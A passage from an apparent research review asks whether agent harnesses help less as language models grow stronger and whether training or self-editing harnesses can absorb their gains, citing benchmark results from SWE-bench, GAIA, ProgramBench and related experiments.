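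Saturation probably doesn't explain the CAIS result, because GPT-5.4 still failed about half the tasks in Terminus-2. In Codex, even the nano model scored 52.1%, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2. CAIS also found that the gain fell between generations, from 25% for GPT-5 to 4% for GPT-5.4.

However, the gain may have shrunk partly because the stronger models depended less on Codex in particular. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% Anthropic reported, and Opus 4.5 scored within 0.2 points of Anthropic's figure, so a bare command line doesn't seem to have lowered the Claude models' scores. OpenAI tunes Codex for its own models, so the smaller ones may have been less able to work in an unfamiliar harness.

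Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Across five Qwen models, OpenCode's lead narrowed from 6.00 points (18 tasks) with the weakest model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. If the two harnesses disagreed on 15% of tasks, which is a guess, each lead would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference between the leads would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 3.3-point narrowing could easily be chance. However, the lead shrank fairly smoothly across the five models, which makes the trend somewhat more believable than the two endpoints alone.

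With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of five DeepSeek models, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, a difference of two tasks. But OpenCode used 37% fewer prompt tokens, so a harness may still save money when it no longer raises the score. With Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode also had a small lead, but it used about twice as many prompt tokens as mini-SWE-agent.

All these comparisons keep the richer harness fixed or nearly fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) instead compares, at each date, the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest agent that used the best outside harness then available. The agent's lead on SWE-bench was largest in late 2024, when harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In the most recent results, which cover models up to October 2025, the two show signs of converging.

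Developers were free to replace old harnesses throughout that period, so the convergence is evidence that new harnesses did not maintain the earlier gain on this benchmark. The institute can't tell whether harnesses really add less, the benchmark is saturated, or developers need time to build a harness for a new model. It also notes that a new model in the simple loop had not previously matched even the last generation's best agent, so if newer models were making harnesses less useful on SWE-bench, the change took more than one generation.

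### A pre-registered prediction that failed

Before collecting any data, Starace registered the prediction that differences between harnesses would be smaller for three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) than for two weaker ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions from GAIA three times in each of three harnesses, for a planned total of 6,255 runs.

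One harness is the ReAct loop. In another, a planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the planner-executor harness, the model writes a plan once and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows percent accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault ended. The gain is the improvement of the better planning harness over ReAct.

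| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

Among the Claude models, the strongest gained the most. On the easier questions, though, the weaker models gained more, as predicted, with a difference between the best and worst harness of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, the effect of the harness varied between models, but not in the predicted direction, and Starace rejected the hypothesis that stronger models gain less.

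The rejection depends heavily on Opus. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness averaged 17 points for the three frontier models and 24 for the two weaker ones, the direction Starace had predicted. Averages over two or three models are weak evidence either way, but GPT-5.5, the best model in the ReAct loop, gained least from planning.

The gains in the table combine the effects of planning and better tools, because the ReAct agent had different web tools and no text editor. Only the two planning harnesses had the same tools, so comparing them is the cleanest test in the study. The difference between them fell from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, which agrees with the prediction for Claude, although Gemini did 11 points better with the executor design. However, this comparison measures how much the kind of planning matters, not how much planning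 adds.

Starace had registered a plan to leave the models' built-in reasoning on, but turned it off to control costs. This makes the experiment weak evidence against absorption, because reasoning is probably the clearest example of something models used to get from a harness and now do themselves.

Opus's gain is also uncertain because counting the faulty runs as failures halves it. The fault occurred after the harness had shortened a long history, so those runs were probably on harder questions than average. Leaving them out therefore probably overstates how well the planning harnesses did. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

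### Harnesses that only stronger models can use

Hu and colleagues found better evidence that the gain does not generally shrink as models get stronger when they tested the same ten models and two harnesses on other kinds of task. They used 70 of ProgramBench's program-rebuilding tasks and all 54 tasks in GitTaskBench, where an agent must work out how to use an existing code repository to do a practical job.

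On ProgramBench, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, so OpenCode didn't help the weaker models more. On GitTaskBench, the Qwen models began to benefit from OpenCode at Qwen3.6-Max, and the DeepSeek models at DeepSeek-V3.1.

Comparing the same models and harnesses across benchmarks removes many of the usual confounds:

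| Model | OpenCode's lead on SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode's lead on all 200 ProgramBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.67 | 8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.67 | 7.34 |

Point gains on the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable, because ProgramBench gives partial credit. But the difference is large, and saturation can't explain it. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 33.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 45.1% on ProgramBench, so it had more room to improve on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode added almost nothing.

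Hu and colleagues think the type of work explains the difference. Issue repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, while rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Task-specific training could also explain it, since developers have had less time to train for ProgramBench, which is newer.

These results also call for caution, partly because a single task is worth almost two points on GitTaskBench. Hu and colleagues cut the step limit on ProgramBench from 1,000 to 300, which may have favoured OpenCode because OpenCode lets a strong model make several tool calls in one step. They also ran every model without its thinking mode, as Starace did. Nobody has yet shown that these gains grow with model strength when thinking mode is on.

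A harness can also need a strong model because the model does part of the harness's work. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a design in which an agent reviews each proposed step before it runs. When the same model proposed and reviewed the steps, the design beat a harness written in code by 1 point with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 4 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It lost by 1 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 12 with the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. As a reviewer, the weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it checked, and its changes did more harm than good.

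The evidence on teams of agents is less clear. Kim and colleagues had proposed that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It then tested the rule on agents that serve users and found no evidence that the gain from extra agents depends on model strength. But results varied so much between combinations of model and task type that the test could not rule out a steep decline in the gain as models get stronger.

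### Why a gain can rise and then fall

In several of these results, models of middling strength gain most. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, more for DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, and almost nothing for V4-Pro. R1 took only 9 steps per task in OpenCode, compared with 18 in mini-SWE-agent, so it was hardly using the richer harness. The gain also rises and then falls across Starace's five models when they are ordered by ReAct score, but this pattern is partly arithmetic because a low ReAct score itself inflates the gain.

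In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at why weak models gain so little. They gave six models harnesses that an AI had revised using records of earlier attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points from a base of 3.6%, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 from 20.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 from 74.2%.

On SkillsBench, a benchmark of written procedures, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one procedure in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it loaded one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. Qwen3-32B also drifted further from the instructions as a run went on. A model graded how closely each one followed them on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

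The ceiling effect that Lin and colleagues suggest can't fully explain why the strongest models gain less. On SkillsBench, Opus solved only 25.6% of tasks with the original harness and gained 5.8 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 5.8% and gained 15.1 points. Each gain is the best result from three revised harnesses, so luck inflates all of them somewhat.

A simple formula shows how both ends of the curve can arise. Suppose a task requires one step that the harness prompts for, such as comparing a rebuilt program with the original. Let a be the chance that the model does this step properly unaided, b the chance that it does so with the harness, and c the chance that it gets everything else right. If these are independent,

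gain = c · (b − a)

The numbers below are invented.

| Case | a | b | c | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 3 |
| Middling model | 30% | 80% | 60% | 30 |
| Strong model | 90% | 95% | 80% | 4 |
| Strong model, tasks with an unfamiliar step | 30% | 80% | 60% | 30 |
| Strong model, tasks that are hard for other reasons | 90% | 95% | 35% | 2 |

A harness adds little to a weak model because the model can't use the help, and little to a strong one because it no longer needs it. The last row resembles DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SWE-bench Pro, where the model fails most tasks but OpenCode doesn't supply what the model lacks. A particular harness can therefore add almost nothing even when the benchmark is far from saturated.

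### Old harnesses on old tasks, new harnesses on new ones

A given harness may help less on tasks that models have mastered, while new harnesses can still help on harder tasks. That would reconcile the conflicting results. OpenCode's small lead on issue repair and larger lead on rebuilding programs fit this explanation. So does Opus's harness gap, which rises from 3 points on the easier GAIA questions to 28 on the harder ones, to the extent that result can be trusted.

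But "mastered" has to mean that the model already carries out the steps the harness would add, not that it solves the tasks, since the strongest DeepSeek model failed two thirds of SWE-bench Pro. Harnesses don't always help on hard tasks, either. On the machine-learning competitions that Brilliantov and colleagues used, only the much weaker Gemma model did better in an elaborate harness than in a single session, and only on one of two measures. In BOBA's chains of 20 coding requests, recent frontier models gained nothing from richer harnesses.

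The first half of the reading has fairly good support, at least for issue repair, but support for the second half is mixed. The reading also risks becoming impossible to refute, because one can always say that the model lacked something when a harness helps and had already learned it when the harness doesn't. An experimenter could avoid this by first counting how often a model in a minimal harness skips the step that the richer harness supplies, then predicting the gain from that count.

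A fair test would follow at least three generations of one model family with reasoning turned on. Wang and Huang add that the tasks must be hard enough that the strongest model does not saturate them, and that the comparison should leave out any harness that fails with every model. The test would also need roughly 2,600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead that narrows from 6 points to 3, under the same guess that two harnesses disagree on 15% of tasks. Repeating each run would somewhat reduce the number of tasks needed, but the public part of SWE-bench Pro has only 731.

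Some results would count clearly against the reading:

- OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench stays the same or grows over the next few Qwen and DeepSeek generations, even as those models learn to explore and test programs properly in mini-SWE-agent. Then a given harness would not lose its value as models master the work.
- New and harder benchmarks keep appearing, and frontier models gain nothing on them from any richer harness, including ones that developers build for those tasks. Then harder tasks would not open new room, and the declining gains on SWE-bench would be closer to the general rule.
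- The gain falls on public benchmarks but holds steady on private tasks of the same type and difficulty. Then training aimed at the benchmarks would explain the shrinkage better than a general rise in ability.

It would take far fewer resources to start by rerunning Starace's harder questions with reasoning on and the same tools in all three harnesses. If Opus's 28-point gap closed, most of the evidence that harder tasks create new room for harness gains would come from Hu and colleagues' two benchmarks.

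## Training experiments: whether a model can absorb what its harness does

Successive models differ in size, data and training, so when a harness helps a newer model less, it is hard to tell whether that model has learned to do what the harness did for earlier models. To test this directly, researchers record how a model works inside a harness, train a model on those records, then remove the harness and measure how much of the gain remains.

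### Three routes into the weights

If a coding model often submits patches without running the tests, a harness can refuse every submission until the tests have run. Developers can also try to train the model to run the tests before submitting, in at least three ways.

The simplest training method is imitation. Developers run a model in the harness, keep the transcripts of successful runs, and train a model to reproduce them. The model and harness that produced the transcripts are the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. If imitation works, the student runs the tests even when nothing forces it to.

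With reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks inside the harness, a program scores the results, and training makes the model's successful outputs more likely. The model can find methods that appear in no transcript. But the score does not reward working without the harness, so if the harness always runs the tests, the model may never learn to request them.

Developers can also train the model to write a longer chain of thought. The model then plans, tries a step, notices an error and goes back, all within one output. It keeps track of the work in its own text instead of relying on a harness to do so between calls. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this, so the routes overlap.

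### From Medprompt to o1-preview

Medprompt, a method from Microsoft researchers, was one of the best-known prompting systems of 2023. For each medical exam question, it looked up similar questions and put them in the prompt with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. It then asked the model to reason step by step, repeated the question with the answer options shuffled each time, and took the most common answer.

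On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% with five worked examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave the questions to o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 96.0% with a plain prompt and cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

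Nori and colleagues then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Worked examples were neutral or harmful on average, and OpenAI already advised against asking the model to think step by step, since it did so anyway. So o1-preview had made the reasoning prompts unnecessary, but voting over several answers, which spends more computation on extra attempts, still helped on every benchmark. GPT-4o with Medprompt answered all of MedQA at 92% accuracy for roughly $50, while o1-preview with five votes reached 96% for roughly $500.

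Memorised questions probably don't explain the result. On 275 questions from a Japanese medical exam held after o1-preview's training cutoff, the model scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. But Medprompt kept a small lead on one of the nine test sets in the main comparison.

The comparison has a clear weakness as evidence of absorption, because o1-preview is not GPT-4 Turbo retrained on Medprompt transcripts, and OpenAI has not disclosed all the ways the two models differ. The new model replaced most of Medprompt, but it may not have learned anything from it.

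### A student that never catches up

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports a controlled version of the experiment, using models small enough to train from scratch. The base model, the model inside the teacher and the student each had two layers and about 0.68 million parameters.

In one task, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four types, in which every bracket must close in the right order. In the other, Sokoban, it solves puzzles by pushing a box onto a target on a 5 × 5 grid with up to three walls. Gai and colleagues also tested on cases unlike those in training, with different bracket frequencies in the first task and longer solutions in the second.

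One harness backtracks. The model proposes a step, and a checker estimates V, the chance that the base model will reach a valid solution from a given point. The harness then retracts the step with probability

max(ε, 1 − V_after / V_before)

where ε is a small minimum. If a step lowers the chance of success from 80% to 20%, the harness retracts it 75% of the time.

The other harness, for Sokoban only, runs A* search, a standard method for finding short paths. It keeps a queue of positions and expands the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of moves so far and h is the distance from the box to the target. At each position, the harness considers only the two moves the model rates most likely.

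The transcripts record the whole search, including the checker's scores or the A* values, and the student learns to write these transcripts by itself. Students trained only on transcripts did worse than the base model. Students that started from the base model and trained on a mixture of transcripts and ordinary solutions performed close to the base model and well below the teacher. Using twenty times as many transcripts barely helped, and neither did longer training, other transcript formats or transcripts of unfamiliar puzzles.

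At test time, however, the student lacks both the loop around the model and the checker that the backtracking harness relies on. In evaluation, one version of this checker runs 1,000 trial completions to estimate a single V. A* search can solve these puzzles without any model, and the model in this harness only shortens the search. Much of the teacher's ability was therefore outside the weights, as it is when a language model calls a chess engine.

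### Larger students, simpler harnesses, longer reasoning

Gai and colleagues then changed the student or the task in three ways, and each narrowed the gap.

Students of 12 sizes, from 0.1 million to 11.5 million parameters, were trained with the same teacher. On Sokoban with backtracking, the largest students overtook the teacher. With A* search, the gap to the teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13, but no student closed it.

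They also tried a simpler harness for the bracket task. When a checker flags the latest bracket as a mistake, this harness deletes the last four brackets and lets the model rewrite them. The student learned to output the delete signal itself. The table shows accuracy in percent for the student whose training included some unfamiliar strings.

| | Familiar strings | Unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|---|
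| Base model | 94.7 | 65.0 |
| Student | 97.0 | 67.7 |
| Teacher with a perfect checker | 99.6 | 87.3 |

Gai and colleagues conclude that the student recovers the teacher's accuracy on familiar strings. Measured against a perfect checker, the student recovered about half of a small gain on familiar strings and an eighth of a large gain on unfamiliar ones. A simpler harness is easier to learn, but these figures are weak evidence that a model of the same size can absorb it.

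Longer reasoning had the largest effect. The task was arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. To evaluate (3 + 4) × 5 − 2, a model can write 7 × 5 − 2, then 2 − 2 (since 35 leaves a remainder of 2), then 0. Each problem in the main test took 20 such steps, and each model learned to write only the first L of them before giving the answer. The harness sampled 16 candidates for each next step and kept one that matched the correct solution.

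Models that wrote few steps did far worse alone than in the harness. Accuracy jumped between L = 18 and L = 19, and from L = 19 on, the model alone matched the harness. To match it in this task, then, the model had to write out almost the entire calculation, so the work that the harness had organised moved into the model's output.

### Eighty-five calls in one answer

To see whether the pattern extends to ordinary language models, Gai and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. In their Branching harness, several calls attempt the problem independently. Further calls each read a group of solutions and write a new one, until one solution remains. If each merging call reads d solutions and there are L rounds of merging, the number of calls is

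1 + d + d² + … + d^L

With d = 4 and L = 3, this comes to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls. The base model scored about 31%, and the teacher reached 43.6% with that tree. The student, which had to write the attempts and the merged solution in one output, levelled off near 36%, so training moved roughly two fifths of the harness's gain into the weights. The student recovered most of the gain for small trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when it imitated trees with three rounds of merging.

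Adjusting more of the 1.7B model's weights helped little, but a 4B student outscored the teacher. A 4B model is usually better at mathematics before it sees any transcripts, so its higher score doesn't prove that it learned to imitate the harness. The teacher was also built on the 1.7B model, and a 4B model in the same harness might have scored higher still.

Gai and colleagues also turned off Qwen's thinking mode, which ruled out the approach that worked best in the arithmetic task. Their student models learned only by imitation, and reinforcement learning might have found a way to solve the problems without copying the tree.

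Transcripts can also be too long to train on. Gai and colleagues put the same harness around QED-Nano, a 4B model specialised in mathematical proofs. Trees of five to seven calls brought no clear gain. A tree of 40 calls brought a clear gain, but its transcripts ran to about 1.4 million tokens, and the model's context window holds only 262,000. They did not train a student because it could not have trained on a whole transcript.

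### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about finding paths. Suppose a graph has six points, A to F, and these one-way connections:

A→B, A→C, B→D, C→A, D→E, F→E

A model that can only look up whether one point connects directly to another can't determine from a single lookup whether there is a route from A to E or from A to F. A harness can combine many lookups by breadth-first search, which explores outwards one step at a time. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and checks connections only to points not yet on the list.

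| Round | Exploring from | Lookups | New points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | 6 | D |
| 3 | D | 2 | E |
| 4 | E | 1 | none |

After 14 lookups, the harness has determined that A leads to E but not to F, because F has a connection out but none in. For N points, the search takes at most N² lookups, and the harness needs to store only a few bits per point.

A student without the harness must answer from the whole list of connections. The theorem describes what it can compute in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Their gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, or test whether enough of their inputs are on. Earlier proofs showed that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers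 and limited numerical precision. A single lookup is easier still, since a circuit can compare the requested pair with every entry at once.

Intuitively, fixed depth might be too little for finding paths because longer paths seem to need more layers. One parallel method first finds all pairs of points within two steps of each other, then within four, then eight. Ten doublings cover a path of about 1,000 steps, and longer paths need more, so a model with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers. A cleverer method could avoid the need for extra layers, but the theorem relies on an assumption that rules this out.

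The assumption concerns NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it can guess. Path-finding belongs to NL because the machine only has to store its current point and a step counter. It guesses each next connection and succeeds if it reaches the destination. Path-finding is also as hard as anything in NL, because any other problem in the class can be turned into path-finding. Each state the machine could be in becomes a point, and each legal step becomes a connection. The machine can succeed exactly when a path leads from the starting state to a successful one.

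Simple fixed-depth circuits can carry out this translation. A circuit in TC⁰ that could find paths could therefore solve every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can decide reachability for all graphs, while a simple harness around a lookup can.

The theorem also covers students that write a short chain of thought, whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the input size n. If each step is one of two symbols and the chain has 2·log₂ n steps, there are n² possible chains. For an input of size 1,024, that is 20 steps and about a million chains. A circuit can check all n² chains in parallel, so the student remains within TC⁰. With 1,024 steps there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ chains, too many for this argument to work.

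### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to a student with a fixed number of layers whose reasoning grows at most logarithmically with the size of the input. If the limit is c log₂ n steps for an input of size n, an input a million times as large allows only about 20c more steps. An AI company's next model is usually larger than its last and reasons for longer, so it can escape both restrictions. Given enough tokens, a model can do the whole search in its own output by writing out the list of reached points after each round.

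The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited size. It doesn't rule out a particular model solving every graph with up to 1,000 points, and it doesn't apply directly to a Sokoban board with 25 squares. In the experiments, the small students may have been unable to represent the search, or training may have failed to find weights that represent it. Better results from larger students fit both explanations, since larger models are often easier to train.

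Developers rarely remove the harness altogether. An agent with a shell can write a short program that runs breadth-first search instead of performing the search in its weights, so the theorem doesn't rule out replacing an elaborate harness with a minimal one. This fits the results of the machine-learning competitions that Brilliantov and colleagues studied, where a strong model with a few tools did as well as harnesses with built-in search trees.

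### Removing the specialised harness but keeping a shell

*Harness-Zero* reports that a student model did catch up with its teacher without getting larger. The student was Qwen3.5-9B in mini-SWE-agent, with a single tool for running commands. The teacher's harness had its own tools, rules and stored advice, so the student could not simply copy the teacher's actions. Instead, a second agent read the guidance in the teacher's harness and corrected the student's proposed steps, using only actions the student could take. The student then trained on the corrected runs.

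Averaged over spreadsheet work, tasks across simulated apps and chemistry problems, the untrained model solved 23.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 41.7% in the specialised harness. After training, it solved 44.3% in mini-SWE-agent alone, using 27 to 86% fewer tokens per task. The corrections guided by the specialised harness seem to have mattered a great deal. In a controlled comparison, training on them led to a score of 30%, compared with 3 to 15% for training on the harness's transcripts or on corrections made without its guidance.

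This student still had a loop, a shell and the results of its own commands. It probably had to learn good habits and knowledge of the field more than how to carry out a long search. The two experiments are therefore more consistent than they seem. A model of fixed size can absorb advice about how to work, but may not be able to absorb a large computation done outside it.

### Training the weights inside a changing harness

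Developers can also improve the model and the harness in turn. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Self-HPO, starting with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent. In each round, the model reviews its failed attempts and proposes six revised harnesses one after another, and the system keeps the best. The model then trains in that harness for 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The tasks it never solved during training become the test set for the next harness search.

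After two rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 61.0% to 69.5%. Wei and colleagues also paired models and harnesses from different stages:

| Harness | Original weights | After first training phase | After second training phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.0 | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| First revision | 64.3 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Second revision | 64.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

Training made the harness more useful to the model, whereas absorbing the harness would have made it less useful. The first revision added 3.3 points for the original model and 6.1 points for the model trained inside it. Nearly all the benefit of the first training phase disappeared when the trained model went back to the original harness.

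The second phase produced a larger lasting gain, but the final model still scored only 64.4% in the original harness, compared with 67.5% for a model trained in that harness throughout. So reinforcement learning inside a harness can make a model more dependent on it. *Harness-Zero* cites a study of coding agents that supports this, in which training across several harnesses did not improve results in a minimal harness that the model had not trained in.

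When Wei and colleagues trained the model to imitate successful transcripts from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, its score rose to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 58.3% to 49.1% on SWE-bench Pro. Letting Opus write a better harness for the model without this training raised both scores, to 69.1% on Verified and 64.8% on Pro.

### Whether alternating beats either alone

Three other projects also train both the model and the harness. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training small Qwen models on their own successful attempts and searching for a better harness. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write harnesses and another to work inside them, and rewards both based on the same result. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) keeps recent attempts in a shared store and uses them to edit the harness and train the model. Training favours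 attempts that scored above the average for their task, whichever version of the harness produced them.

| Method | Test | Harness only (%) | Weights only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-HPO | SWE-bench Verified | 65.2 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| WHALE | Competition mathematics | 0.4 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| JoMoHa | ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| HarnessX | GAIA | 37.4 | no comparison | 41.7 |
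| HarnessX | WebShop (online shopping) | 49.0 | no comparison | 54.0 |

Changing both the harness and the weights did better in every row, but the evidence varies in quality. The HarnessX scores are the best of many rounds, measured on the same tasks that guided the changes. The 4.3-point lead on GAIA amounts to about four tasks. By the last round, the leads had shrunk to 3.4 points on GAIA and 4 on WebShop. There is also no weights-only run to show whether training alone would have done as well.

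Improving both the model and the harness usually takes more computation than improving one. Kim and colleagues provide a fairer test by also spending the full training budget first and the full harness-search budget afterwards. This sequence scored 15.6% in mathematics, while short alternating phases scored 24.8%. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the scores were 43.0% and 48.3%, respectively. A long phase fits one part too closely to the current version of the other, which then changes. The advantage of alternating may be slightly inflated, because Kim and colleagues picked the best point of each run by its test score.

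It is less certain that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. In Self-HPO, the final harness alone added 3.5 points, the final weights alone added 3.4, and the two together added 8.5, which is 1.6 more than the sum. Each combination had three runs, with a standard deviation of around one point where Wei and colleagues report it. The 1.6-point difference therefore has a standard error of about one point and could be due to chance.

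WHALE's mathematics test has a clearer example of one improvement enabling another. Before training, nearly all the model's answers ran into the length limit, and no harness the search tried fixed this. A harness search with 46,080 attempts raised the share of properly finished answers by only 0.6 points. After a short phase of training, a search with 4,608 attempts raised it by 3.5 points, more than 50 times as much per attempt. This fits the definition of a compounding gain, at least for one step. However, the weights had been the bottleneck, and removing a bottleneck can bring a large gain only once.

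Alternation can also make performance much worse. When Wu and colleagues alternated long phases without coordinating them, success on ALFWorld rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. To find out why, they tested one saved harness with two versions of the model. The harness lowered the earlier version's score by 4 points and the later version's by 17.

In one task, the later model had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. It finished in 14 turns without the harness but ran out of turns with it. The harness looked up the last action under the wrong name in its own records, so it didn't detect that the sponge was clean and kept sending the model back to clean it. But most of the damage was to the model's weights. Even without any learned harness, the model's success rate had fallen from 82.5% to 48.0%, possibly because it had trained on runs that bad guidance had spoiled.

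None of these experiments shows gains that keep growing from round to round. Self-HPO gained 6.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in its first round and 1.7 in its second. It stopped there because its rule was to end once the set of unsolved tasks stabilized. In WHALE's Wikipedia test, harness searches from the third cycle on made the model worse at extracting answers from the documents it found. All four projects used small or medium-sized open models, so frontier models might behave differently.

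Training both parts is also slower than editing a harness alone, because every round of Self-HPO includes a reinforcement-learning run on eight data-centre GPUs. The same step would cost far more for a frontier model.

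## Experiments in which AI rewrites its own harness

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, let four models edit their own harnesses. Five rounds of editing usually took 9 to 14 hours and cost $23 to $650, depending on the model. The weights stay frozen in such experiments, so any acceleration has to come from the harness.

### From failed runs to new code

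Nearly all of these experiments use the same loop. A frozen model, the solver, attempts a batch of tasks in the current harness while a program saves every command, output and score. An agent called the proposer then reads these records, looks for causes of failure and edits the harness. The system tests the new version, keeps or rejects it, and begins the next round.

In one of Xu's runs, GLM-5.3 had to find a figure in nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. One of its commands printed almost 400,000 characters, and all of them went into the history. The model later found the right figure, but its next request exceeded the input limit, and the run ended before the model wrote its answer. After reading records of similar failures, GLM-5.3 added code that shows only part of a long output and saves the rest to a file. With that change, it answered the same question correctly.

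Systems differ in how they decide which edits to keep. Xu accepts any version that runs without crashing. *HarnessX* is meant to reject an edit if any task that the solver used to pass now fails. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and falls on neither.

Picking the harness with the highest score also rewards luck. *HarnessX* estimates that chance can move a single round's score on its 103 GAIA tasks by 8.5 points in either direction. If a harness never changed over 15 rounds and each round's score varied independently by that much, its best round would score about 7.5 points above its average. That estimate is somewhat high because the tasks are the same in every round. Still, a best score on the tasks that guided the editing is weak evidence of a gain, and the better studies report scores on held-out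 tasks, which are not used to edit or select the harness.

### Whether the proposer uses what it builds

In many experiments the proposer is a strong model working in a fixed harness that people built. If it writes a tool that searches long logs quickly, only the solver gets to use it. The proposer may still make better edits later because it has more records to read, but its own harness never changes. A proposer that runs on the harness it edits can also use the tool on the next batch of logs. Gains can compound directly only in this second arrangement, which 4 of 12 earlier systems have by Xu's count.

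*Self-Harness* only partly counts as one of the four. Its proposer receives a summary of failure patterns and returns a structured plan, which a separate program applies. Better tools for reading and editing files would therefore help the proposer little. The table gives pass rates in percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Tasks whose records the proposer read | Other tasks |
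|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |

Scores in both columns rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark in the study. But the rule for keeping edits also uses the second column's scores, so those tasks are not fully held out, and luck inflates the scores in both columns.

The idea of a self-editing program predates the current interest in harnesses. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, applied recursive self-improvement to code generation, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applied it to a whole coding agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions and branches more often from those that score well and have few offspring. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 rounds its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 training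 tasks from the coding benchmark Polyglot, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Throughout, a fixed, handwritten procedure used the test results to set what the agent worked on.

*Hyperagents* makes that part editable too, by combining the solver and proposer in one program that can change almost all of itself. This brought no visible advantage in coding, although the median score of five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the training tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The design is aimed at other kinds of work, because an agent that gets better at coding probably also gets better at editing its own code, while one that gets better at judging research papers doesn't learn anything about editing code.

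Meta-Harness (2026), the system that Haldar described, goes back to an outside proposer, which does not benefit from what it finds.

### Starting from 49 lines

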